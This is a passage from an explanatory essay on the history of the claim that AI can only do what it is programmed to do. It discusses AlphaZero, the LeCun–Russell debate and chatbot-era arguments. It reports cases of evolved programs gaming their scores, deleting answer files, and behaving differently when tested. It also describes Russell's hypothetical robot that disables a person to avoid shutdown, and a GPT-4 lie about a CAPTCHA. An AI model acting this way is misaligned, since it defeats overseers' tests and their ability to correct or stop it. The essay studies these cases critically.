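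The network now predicts 0.264, and the error has dropped to about 0.54. A real network adjusts all its weights at once in this way and repeats the process with new examples, often hundreds of thousands of times. Samuel had to list the features of a checkers position himself, and his program learned only their weights, but a network with many layers also learns the features.

The program nanoGPT, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published at the end of 2022, shows how little of a language model people write themselves. Its core is about 600 lines long, half defining the network and half running the training. It can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. That model has about 124 million weights, or some 200,000 for every line. Neither the 600 lines nor the much longer mathematical libraries they rely on contain any English grammar.

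"Not programmed" therefore means only that nobody chose the values of the weights or wrote down the rule they jointly carry out. The computer still follows its code exactly, and people choose the objective and the data, decide when to stop training, and connect the outputs to a device such as a screen or a weapon.

Programmers argued about this in *AI: Threat or panacea?*, a thread from about 2019 on the software developers' site CodeProject. A user called ZurdoDev wrote that computers do exactly what people tell them to, so there is no threat unless a programmer makes them choose badly. Dean Roddey answered that neural networks "aren't programmed, they are trained". ZurdoDev conceded that a network was not simply doing what a programmer had written, but insisted that "it CAN'T do anything that the code won't allow".

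That is true, but it rules out very little. The one-weight network's code allows any value of w, including negative values that make it bet on the losing side, and nanoGPT's code allows any setting of its 124 million weights. Roddey challenged ZurdoDev to write a program by hand that could recognise any picture of a banana. He pointed out that a network can learn to do this without anyone programming in anything about bananas, and that the same algorithm can learn to find patterns in financial transactions. He was wrong to suggest that trained networks are much less deterministic than other programs, but his argument does not depend on that.

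### Go, chess and shogi

In September 2014, readers of the discussion site MetaFilter argued about Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a thread called *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*. A programmer with the username saulgoodman assured the others that chess programs "just work by rote", applying human knowledge of chess more consistently than people can. Someone cited Zillions of Games as a counterexample, since it needs only the rules of a game and then beats its user by searching ahead. This was a fair reply, but saulgoodman was largely right about the best chess programs of 2014, which judged positions by features that people had chosen.

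This approach failed in the board game Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, nobody had found good rules of thumb for the game, so programs had to learn it. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from a database of human games and then by playing against itself. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 guide for lay readers, notes that as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one.

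The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. DeepMind reported in 2017 that it had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Later that year DeepMind applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the knowledge of the games that the researchers gave AlphaZero. They supplied the rules and a grid-shaped format for positions and moves, used the typical number of legal moves to decide how much randomness to add during practice, and set a maximum length for games. They gave it no openings, piece values or human games.

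AlphaZero's network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and a prediction, v, of the result. Since its weights start out random, both are worthless at first. Before each move in training, the program explores 800 lines of play, concentrating on moves that the network favours and that have led to good positions, while still trying some it has neglected. It then picks a move, with more chance of picking those it explored most. At the end of the game the rules give the true result, z, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training changes the weights to reduce

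(z − v)² − Σ π log p

together with a small term that discourages large weights. The first part is the squared error from the pawn example. In the second part, p is the probability the network gave to a move, π is the share of the search that went to that move, and Σ adds up the results for all the moves. This part is lowest when the network's probabilities match the search.

The search examines where each move leads, so it usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. The network improves by learning to imitate those choices, which makes the next search stronger. The actual result of each game keeps the training directed at winning.

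Silver and colleagues then played 100 games in each contest. Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs in chess and shogi.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

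The training times are short because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games in parallel. Stockfish had a fixed minute for each move and only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions, so it might have done better under other conditions. These conditions hardly affect the claim about ability, since Stockfish was itself far stronger than any person. Unlike Stockfish, AlphaZero was not given its chess knowledge by its makers. It discovered all twelve of the most common human openings during training.

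Samuel had said his program beat him because of its memory, accuracy and speed. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so speed cannot explain AlphaZero's results against Stockfish. AlphaZero was still far faster than any person, but its advantage over Stockfish came from better judgement, learned in training, about which positions to examine.

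According to *Learning to Play*, AlphaZero was the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. Only its method was general, since DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and the chess network could not play shogi. A MetaFilter user called serif had argued in 2014 that even a chess program that thought for itself would think only about chess, and that was still true of AlphaZero. These programs therefore refuted the strict ability claim even more clearly than Deep Blue had, but not the broad one. Single models that could work in many fields came a few years later. AlphaZero did not count against the aims claim either, since it pursued only the goal its makers had set, which was to win.

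AlphaGo also revived the argument about whether a machine can originate anything. No expert had expected its 37th move in one game against Lee, and the move made experts rethink how to play. In *Can computers surprise us?*, Delacroix (2021) argued that Lovelace's remark still held. For Delacroix, originating something means interpreting people's shared expectations and challenging them in a way people can still understand, which learning machines arguably could not do. The definition is reasonable, but it makes Lovelace's remark irrelevant to takeover, because a machine could outdo people at anything with a measurable result without originating anything in this sense.

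### Full marks for the wrong thing

People who made the literal-obedience reply had relied mostly on folklore and thought experiments. Many of their best real cases come from artificial evolution, in which a program makes varied copies of a design, scores each with a formula called a fitness function, and breeds from the best. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers whose experiments had surprised them.

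One system, GenProg, evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each repair by how many tests the software passed. For a faulty sorting program, the researchers' tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One evolved program deleted those files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave that program and all the others full marks.

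Both cases support the literal-obedience reply, because the programs did what the score rewarded. The deleted files do not clearly refute the access claim. The researchers ran the evolved programs where they could delete files and had not ruled this out, which was closer to careless permission than to a break-in.

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their simulated lives which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always presented food and poison alternately, so a network could get nearly everything right by eating every other object. They fixed the problem by presenting the objects in random order. The case is a documented counterpart to the tank story, and it supports the learning reply, because nobody wrote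 or wanted the rule, which came from an accidental pattern in the data.

Charles Ofria's experiment is harder to reconcile with the claim about aims. Ofria was studying programs that copied themselves and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a program mutated, he measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level, then began to rise. He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying.

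Ofria changed the test's inputs to match those outside it. The programs then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster outside it. Ofria solved the problem only by tracking each line of descent and removing any program that was actually copying itself faster than its ancestors.

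Judged by behaviour alone, these programs kept getting around obstacles to reach a result that Ofria was trying to prevent. But he had built a world in which programs that copied themselves faster would spread, as Ray had done with Tierra, so the result followed from a rule he had set. The case supports the learning reply better than it refutes the aims claim. It also shows that repeated testing can select for programs that behave well only during the test, without any of them intending to deceive.

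A CodeProject contributor who worked with AI wrote that a validated system tends to do what it was programmed for, "And nothing more". But the alternating networks and Ofria's programs had passed their makers' tests. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions, so their collection is not evidence of how often such surprises happen. They thought the most common surprise in their field was probably a gap between what the score measured and what the researchers intended.

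### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known researchers who dismissed warnings of takeover in these years mostly did not use the programming objection. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, made the most famous dismissal in a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". He said either might become a real problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now.

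Ng thought that human-level AI would need very different methods. He noted that translation programs had read far more text than any person could, yet translated much worse. He did not think that creativity would always be beyond computers, so he held only that the danger was distant. He came closer to the aims claim when he said that he saw no path for the software he worked on "to turn evil", but Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without being evil. Ng repeated the comparison in March 2016, in the week AlphaGo first played Lee, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

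The *Superintelligence FAQ* took the comparison literally. It described a Mars that can support 10 billion people, with a population that starts at 100 and doubles every twenty years, where nobody worries until the planet is three-quarters full. The FAQ puts that date at year 458, with six years left to act. The correct date is about year 523, but the argument still holds, because with steady doubling the last quarter fills up in 20 × log₂(4/3) years, or a little over eight.

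People living on Mars could count themselves and see overpopulation coming, but nobody could measure how far AI still had to go. Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to beating a champion in about six months. The argument that AI's dangers were far off was therefore only as reliable as the forecast behind it. In 2016 the FAQ stated that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. Its editors later added a note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did better than 89 per cent of people on university and law exams, and stronger models have followed.

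Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a survey. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, it went to 193 fellows of the main American AI society and had one question, about when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never. In *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

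In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that the survey had no question about a threat. They revealed that Russell had answered "more than 25 years". They cited a survey by Bostrom that included such a question, in which more than half the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or catastrophically. They recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called atomic power "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

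One famous mistake doesn't show that experts who dismiss a technology are usually wrong. But Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, because a person can think a danger is thirty years away and still take it seriously. Etzioni replied in November that time would tell. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

Etzioni's argument, like Ng's, was about how far off superintelligence was. The 20 people who answered "never" may have believed that an AI cannot exceed its programmers, but nobody asked them for their reasons. Dafoe and Russell argued that the risk came from starting a system that pursues its objectives more intelligently than the people who chose them, since the effects might be unpredictable and irreversible. A survey about when superintelligence would arrive could not answer this point, which they credited to Wiener.

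### The robot that fetches coffee

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, did defend a form of the aims claim. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun (2019) argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolutionary past. Intelligence does not produce such a drive "any more than horns do". Orangutans are highly intelligent, but they live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun reasoned that because AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give them. They allowed that superintelligent robots might exist and even fight a world war, but expected them to remain under human command.

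This is a good answer to anyone who expects a machine to rebel out of pride or anger, as Lord Kano had on Slashdot, but it does not answer Bostrom. When someone made a similar argument on MetaFilter in 2014, a reader, dgaicun, replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on machines having a human impulse to violence, because a machine with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Researchers call this idea instrumental convergence.

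LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, where Russell, Tony Zador and others argued about it. A LessWrong post, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, preserves the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch it off on the way, but the robot can first press a button that disables that person. Russell argued that the robot's best plan always includes pressing the button, even if it has no emotions and no instinct for survival.

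Suppose the robot scores 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person will switch it off. If it goes straight for the coffee, it scores 0.99 on average. If it disables the person first, it scores 1, so it does that. Zador objected that other people would retaliate. If they stop the robot 5 per cent of the time, disabling the person is worth only 0.95, and the robot goes straight for the coffee. Russell answered that this changed the problem he had set. It did, but a real robot would face the changed problem. His conclusion holds only where interfering with the switch is less risky than leaving it alone.

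LeCun answered that only "unbelievably stupid" designers would leave out a safeguard, and he compared them to engineers who build cars without brakes. In the example, a 10-point penalty for disabling a person would lower that plan's score to −9. But if the robot can also lock the door, and nobody has thought to penalise that, locking the door still scores 1. Richard Mallah wrote in the thread that there are too many such conditions to add one by one, and that companies have strong reasons to start selling before they have finished adding them.

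LeCun wanted objectives that people could change when problems appeared, and did not claim that designers would foresee every problem. He argued that societies had long used laws to correct companies in this way. Russell replied that fossil-fuel companies had outwitted everyone else for decades while pursuing profit. They also disagreed about Facebook. LeCun said it had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, which he took as proof that people could notice a wrong objective and change it. Russell took it as proof that clever people had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system.

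The Facebook case supports both of them, because they disagreed about whether people get a second chance, as Samuel and Yudkowsky had. Lehman and colleagues report both successful and failed corrections. Researchers repaired GenProg's scoring each time the program exploited a flaw in it, and GenProg went on to produce working software. But when William Punch and a group of physicists evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the program put all the atoms at a single point. The physicists corrected their energy model, the program found another physically impossible answer, and they gave up on the collaboration, which they could do safely because the atoms were simulated.

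LeCun thought that high-stakes mistakes of this kind would not happen by accident. "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such", he wrote. This is a stronger claim than Samuel's, which was only that a machine's aims come from people. The cases collected by Lehman and colleagues count against LeCun's claim as a general rule about failures, since nobody explicitly designed a program to delete the answer files. But none of those failures came close to threatening humanity, so they do not show that an accident on that scale is likely.

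Towards the end of the thread, he made the stronger technical point that almost no AI system of 2019 pursued an objective while in use. People trained it in advance and then ran it with fixed weights, so it could not deviate from what it had learned. This was mostly correct, and it weakens the comparison between those systems and Russell's robot. But what a system has learned may not be what its objective was meant to teach. A network that had learned to alternate between eating and refusing would keep alternating if the order of the food changed, and would start eating poison.

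LeCun also thought the discussion was premature because nobody had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, truly intelligent machine. He did not use the access claim. As a last defence, if a machine did escape control, he suggested that people could attack its hardware or send another machine to neutralise it. He was sure the second machine would win because, he said, specialised machines always beat general ones. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish, a program built only for chess, is a possible counterexample, though each trained copy of AlphaZero also specialised in a single game.

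Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who tried to summarise the two positions fairly, suspected that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and Russell would not. He also worried that, even if machines did not have bad objectives, someone might release a dangerous system through greed or stupidity. As systems and companies gained power, he thought, mistakes would do more harm and leave less time to react.

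Roddey had a similar worry on CodeProject. When another programmer doubted that AI would ever pursue harmful goals outside its makers' control, Roddey answered that it would not have to take over, because "it'll apply for the job and get approved". He expected governments and companies to put such systems in charge of weapons and surveillance because the systems could handle more information than people, and faster. The idea that people would hand over control themselves is part of the access reply.

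## "It is only code": the argument about chatbots, 2022 to early 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months millions of people were talking to a trained system. Dean Roddey had needed to explain what a neural network was before he could argue about one, but now anyone could try one by typing a question. The argument continued, partly because a chatbot's answers do not show how it produces them.

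### What people think a chatbot does

In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, surveyed Americans about what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. Forty-five per cent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. About a third gave other responses, including the correct one, that it generates text from patterns it learned in training. A guide from Case Western Reserve University explains that a language model has no explicit database of verified information. Many chatbots can search the web, so the database answer is not always wrong, but the model still writes the reply.

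Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, worried that people who believe chatbots look up their answers in a database will trust them too much. The belief also makes it seem obvious that an AI cannot exceed its programmers. If people had stored every answer or written every line of a script, a chatbot could hardly know anything they did not.

The misunderstanding does not necessarily make people complacent. Two-thirds of those surveyed chose the database or the script, and more than half supported regulating AI, so at least 16 per cent must have done both.

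### Andreessen's toaster

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published the best-known restatement of the objection, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on 6 June 2023. That spring, the physicist Max Tegmark and Elon Musk had led a public call to pause the development of powerful AI. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had then signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction. Shin (2023) reported in *Fortune* that Andreessen wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington.

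In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) discusses, Marc Andreessen attributed the fear of AI to an old myth about our own creations destroying us, which runs from *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his central argument that the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity is "a profound category error", because billions of years of evolution prepared animals, but not AI, to fight for survival. He described AI as "math – code – computers" that people build, own, use and control, and said it would no more come alive than a toaster would.

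People build, own and use AI, but that does not mean they control it. Robert Morris built his worm in 1988, and people owned every computer it ran on, yet for a while nobody could stop it. Whether people will keep control of AI is in dispute, but Andreessen put his answer at the end of a list of undisputed facts without arguing for it.

A reader of The Free Press objected to the argument that AI has no goals because it is not alive. The reader wrote that something made of mathematics and code could still have goals, or could pursue the goals people gave it without human sense or morality. This is plainly right in the sense of "goal" that matters for takeover. A noughts-and-crosses program is not alive, but it chooses moves that avoid a loss, whatever its opponent does. A toaster is not alive either, but it is harmless mainly because it does not choose between actions by their results.

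Andreessen made a stronger argument when he asked for a testable hypothesis. He complained that people who warned of catastrophe could not say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near. That is a fair complaint about many warnings, but his own claim that "people control AI" needs a test too. If it is a statement about the world, some possible behaviour by an AI system must count against it.

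A commenter in a 2025 online discussion put the objection more bluntly, writing that computers had never shown initiative or free will and "ALWAYS follow the software the devs have told them to execute". Someone answered that the chess program Stockfish only follows its programming and can still beat Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player. A reader of a 2023 newsletter article on AI risk had argued, more subtly, that software needs no agency to do something its creators did not intend, which is a bug, or to copy itself to another computer, which is a virus. The reader meant that people should stop discussing software as if it were a creature, but if software can do harm without agency, its lack of agency does not make it safe.

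### Predicting the next word

A second form of the objection is that a chatbot only predicts the next word. Language models do try to find the next word of an incomplete text, as a University of Illinois course page explains. But the word "only" misleadingly suggests that a task that is simple to state must need only simple abilities.

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. During training, the text itself supplies the right answer. If the model gave that answer a probability of p, a common way of scoring the error is

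−log₂ p

which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, about 10 bits for one in a thousand, and 0 for certainty. The training procedure changes the weights to make the average error smaller. The formula contains nothing about how the model should arrive at its probabilities.

Suppose the training text contains many sums such as "347 + 586 = 933", and treat each answer as a single word. There are 900 three-digit numbers, which gives 900 × 900 = 810,000 such sums and 1,799 possible answers, from 200 to 1,998. A model that guesses evenly across this range has an error of log₂ 1,799, or about 10.8 bits, on each answer. A model that has memorised a tenth of the sums does well on those and badly on the rest. A model that can add has almost no error on any of them. Training to reduce this error therefore favours a model that learns to add, even though addition is not part of the objective.

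The same reasoning applies to any text whose next word is hard to work out, such as the murderer's name in Ilya Sutskever's detective story. Training a model to predict text therefore sets no simple limit on what it may have to learn to predict well, and certainly doesn't limit it to what its programmers know.

But rewarding a model for learning something does not guarantee that it will learn it. With enough memory, a model could store all 810,000 sums without learning to add. To find out what it has learned, researchers have to test it on sums it has not seen or examine its weights. Much ordinary text is also predictable from shallow patterns, so a model can reduce its error a good deal without understanding much.

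Predicting what people write is also different from finding out what is true. A good predictor will complete "The Great Wall of China is visible from" with "space", because people often repeat that myth. And the argument does not show that a model that predicts well has any aim of its own.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gave a better reason for doubt than the claim that a chatbot is only code. She told The Hub, a Canadian news site, in June 2023 that people learn about the world by acting on it from infancy, and that much of what they learn never gets into Wikipedia or any other text. Language models learn passively from language, so she did not think they could have that kind of knowledge. Her argument about what the data contain could be right about some skills and wrong about others, and only tests of particular abilities can show how much the missing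 knowledge limits a model.

"Only predicts the next word" also became less accurate as a description of training. Even in 2023, companies adjusted their models after the prediction stage to make them answer questions. That year, a reader of the newsletter article asked why anyone still worried about the aims of a system trained on prediction. He wrote that he would have understood the worry if the main method had been reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for its results. By 2025 companies were using much more reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding models for correct solutions to problems in mathematics and programming, so by this reader's standard the worry had become more reasonable. The models still produced one word after another, just as AlphaZero produces one move after another, but they were no longer trained only to produce a likely continuation.

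### Drives that somebody has to build in

Yann LeCun didn't dispute that machines could become more intelligent than people. He still held, as he had in his 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In his interview with The Hub he added that superhuman AI would not "just emerge". People would have to build it explicitly, starting with systems less intelligent than themselves, which they could run in a sandbox and turn off. He said that if they couldn't make it safe, they would not build it. He compared demanding proof of safety in 2023 to demanding safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had a working one.

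In the same series of interviews, Yoshua Bengio answered by citing instrumental convergence, the idea that a machine with almost any goal has reason to protect itself. He added that it might please or fool people in order to control its surroundings. As with Russell's coffee robot, the argument holds only where resisting people is worth the risk. Bengio's answer shows that a drive nobody built in could appear, but experiments are needed to find out how often it would appear in a real system.

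Such behaviour could also come from the training data. In December 2025 a Slashdot commenter, replying to a prediction that superintelligence would look down on human greed, pointed out that people train language models on human writing, so the models "will be just as infected". That writing includes threats, lies and accounts of people clinging to power. A model that learns to predict it learns something about how greedy people behave, even though no engineer decided to build in greed. The ability to write a tyrant's speech does not imply a desire to be a tyrant. But it is no longer safe to assume, as LeCun did, that AI will lack the drives evolution gave people unless engineers build them in, because the training data came from people.

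LeCun called the chatbots of the day "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that better systems would replace them within five years. He said he had a potential solution but had not built it, so nobody knew whether it worked. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* describes his preferred design as safe by construction, because the system pursues explicit objectives within built-in guardrails. His confidence that AI would be safe thus depended on companies abandoning the kind of AI that they were all still selling in early 2026.

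He expected the market to help, since nobody would want a dangerous machine. His example was the nuclear-powered car, which people considered in the 1950s but never built. But buyers could easily see what was wrong with a nuclear car, and ordinary cars did the same job. An AI system might be very useful for years before it did anything alarming, and a company that refused to use it would lose business to competitors that used it.

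### The Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell made these arguments to a large audience in Toronto on 22 June 2023, at the Munk Debate, a regular public event. They opposed the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat", which Bengio and Tegmark defended.

Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience supported the motion and 33 per cent opposed it, and 92 per cent were willing to change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a 3-point swing against the motion and a win for LeCun and Mitchell. That fits the final vote of 64 to 36 reported in *The Global Pulse on AI Existential Risk*, a company's blog post. A member of the online audience gave the result as 61 to 39 in an early account.

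Either way, the vote is poor evidence of what persuaded anyone. The voting system apparently failed at the end of the evening, and the organisers asked for votes by email instead. If 500 people had replied, chance alone could have moved the result by about 4 points in either direction, even if they were a random sample of the audience. People who answer emails may not be representative. The swing also measures only the net change, so many more people could have switched in opposite directions than the 3 per cent who Munk Debates (2023) reported had changed their opinions.

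The two winners disagreed. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive fairly soon and that engineers would make it safe. Mitchell thought it was too far off to worry about, and warned against "unfounded speculations of emerging superintelligent AI" (quoted in *Munk Debate on AI*). If LeCun was right about the timing, Mitchell's main reason for not worrying was wrong. LeCun's own reason was also an odd one for opposing the motion, because a danger that engineers must work hard to remove is still a danger.

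Mitchell's complaint about exaggeration had more substance. The press had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs, and lied to the worker about why it needed help. She looked into the story and told The Hub that GPT-4 could not use the web. A person had prompted it, suggested the website for hiring workers, and typed everything in. On her account, the episode is evidence that the model would write a lie, but not that it could gain access by itself.

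Tegmark argued that companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that did not, until people had lost control and were no longer economically useful. This was his most awkward argument for his opponents, and it did not depend on an AI breaking into any system. Mitchell replied that AI would not become capable or autonomous enough for this in the near future. If that forecast is wrong, she has no other answer to the argument about competition.

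Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a similar division on a larger scale, between those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject, and LeCun was still not worried after arguing about instrumental convergence at length.

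### Grown, not built

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain the learning reply to general readers by saying that companies grow AI systems rather than build them, because engineers understand the training procedure but not the weights it produces.

The phrase is a fair answer to "it is only code", since a gardener chooses the seed and the soil but does not design the leaves. Yudkowsky and Soares went much further, arguing that training for one result can produce a mind that wants something else. They mainly compared this to evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever led to more surviving offspring, yet it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception. People know what evolution selected them for and do not care. A superintelligence might likewise understand what its makers wanted,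 pursue something different, and use up the resources that people need to live.

Critics make their best case when they accept that nobody writes an AI's aims but deny that the rest of the argument follows. Evolution had no intentions and could not start again when early humans developed the wrong tastes, whereas trainers can choose examples of the conduct they want, test the result and train the system further. People bred wolves into dogs without understanding their brains, and most dogs do roughly what their owners want. So an AI that is trained rather than written may be hard to predict and still turn out well enough.

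Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people could always overpower a dog that turned out badly. Testing also has its limits, as Charles Ofria found when his self-copying programs evolved to behave differently when they were being tested. These are good reasons not to rely on correction, but they don't show that it will fail every time. The claim in the book's title depends on correction failing almost every time.

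Commenters on the book also doubted whether a grown mind would have one steady aim. One compared most minds to scrap iron, which is far less magnetised than it could be because its parts point in different directions. Another noted that two copies of Stockfish do not cooperate merely because they are the same program. The Stockfish example is weaker than it seems, since each copy has the job of beating the other, and copies with a shared task might work together very well. The scrap iron comparison is harder to dismiss. A system with many half-formed tendencies might do a lot of damage, but it would be less likely to carry out a long plan against everyone else.

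### Permits, pay and the power switch

Even people who accepted that a chatbot might have bad aims often doubted that it could act on them. The 2023 newsletter article asked what an AI would do with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. It argued that the AI could not simply build a robot army, because a large factory needs permits, local officials want to meet the person in charge, and workers would wonder what they were making. The article advised keeping AI out of weapons and essential infrastructure, whatever its aims.

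One reader answered that he could already earn money in a remote job and pay people to do things in cities he would never visit, so an AI could do the same. If governments forbade AI systems to spend money, there would be extreme economic pressure to let them. Another reader pointed out that keeping people involved in every physical process would mean giving up much of what makes AI valuable. The obstacle the author described was real, but his readers gave reasons why people might remove it themselves.

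The discussion under Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* in December 2025 reached the same point by discussing the off switch. The post summarised an essay by James O'Sullivan of University College Cork, who argued that talk of inevitable superintelligence gives power to the companies building it and distracts from harm that AI already does. Many commenters agreed, then went on to insult Elon Musk.

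One of them predicted that a superintelligent machine would see how greedy people are and conclude that it was superior to them. A second replied that it would also notice how easily people could switch it off. The first scoffed that nobody could switch off Google, and that owners would never include an off button because they could not bear to lose an hour's revenue. The second said a government could disconnect the data centres from the grid, and the backup generators would eventually stop. The first answered that governments had never dared to break up the big technology companies. The second reminded him what governments had done during the Covid pandemic.

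In 2000 a Slashdot reader hoped that someone would fit a big red power switch. By 2025 these two were arguing about whether anyone would be willing to press it. The man with the generators was right that people could cut the power to a data centre, but that would stop the system only if it ran nowhere else. A switch is also little use if the owners would lose too much by pressing it. The pandemic shows only that governments will accept enormous losses once they agree that there is an emergency.

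### The Extropians meet again

In January 2026 four veterans of the Extropians list argued about AI in an online meeting. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports the meeting from an openly pro-AI point of view. In 1998 the list had mostly assumed that machines would surpass people and had argued about how fast. The four veterans were still interested in the speed, but they now argued mainly about whether to build such machines at all.

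Max More stressed the danger of not building advanced AI. He argued that everyone alive is dying of old age and that AI might help to prevent it. Natasha Vita-More questioned whether people should expect an AI to share all their values. She told the others that they were good people who had known each other for decades, and yet "We're not aligned." But friends who disagree can usually live together because none of them is strong enough to act without the others' consent, and a superintelligence might be.

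Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had trusted a sufficiently intelligent machine to find out what was right, now thought that anyone who built one with present methods would kill everyone. He considered his later project of designing a friendly AI a failure because companies had switched to systems whose workings they could not inspect. He wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He would call humanity's survival a success even if it meant a conventional war.

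Mindplex reports much less of Anders Sandberg's position. He and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that destroys humanity because it can use people's atoms to make paperclips. Participants in the meeting also argued for several layers of imperfect safeguards instead of the method Yudkowsky demanded, which would have to work the first time, or for using existing language models to develop more transparent AI. Mindplex's writer was not troubled by the lack of transparency, since people are black boxes to one another too. However, people had only about three years' experience of chatbots, compared with thousands of years of learning what to expect from one another.

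## Abilities and aims that nobody wrote: evidence from 2025 and 2026

Marc Andreessen complained in 2023 that people who feared AI offered no testable hypothesis. Mathematics is a good test of the ability claim, because a proof is right or wrong no matter who wrote it. In the autumn of 2026 AI systems proved results that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and computers checked the proofs. The researchers used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments, with a program that accepts each step only if it follows logically from what came before. People still have to check that the final statement means what they think it means, but they do not have to trust the author.

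### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its density set to 1, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid moving at velocity u. The right side adds up the forces on it from differences in the pressure p, from the viscosity ν (the fluid's resistance to flow) and from an outside force f. For about 90 years nobody had known whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for solving each.

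OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, concludes that a fluid starting at rest can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. The force sets up a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until its speed is infinite. It is easy to choose a motion that reaches infinite speed and calculate the force needed to produce it, but that force normally becomes infinite too. OpenAI's agents had to find a motion in which the other terms in the Navier–Stokes equations grow without limit but cancel so exactly that the force stays smooth. The energy must also stay finite, which is possible if the fast region shrinks quickly enough. A ball of fluid with radius r and speed v has energy proportional to v²r³, so if v grows as 1/r, the energy falls in proportion to r.

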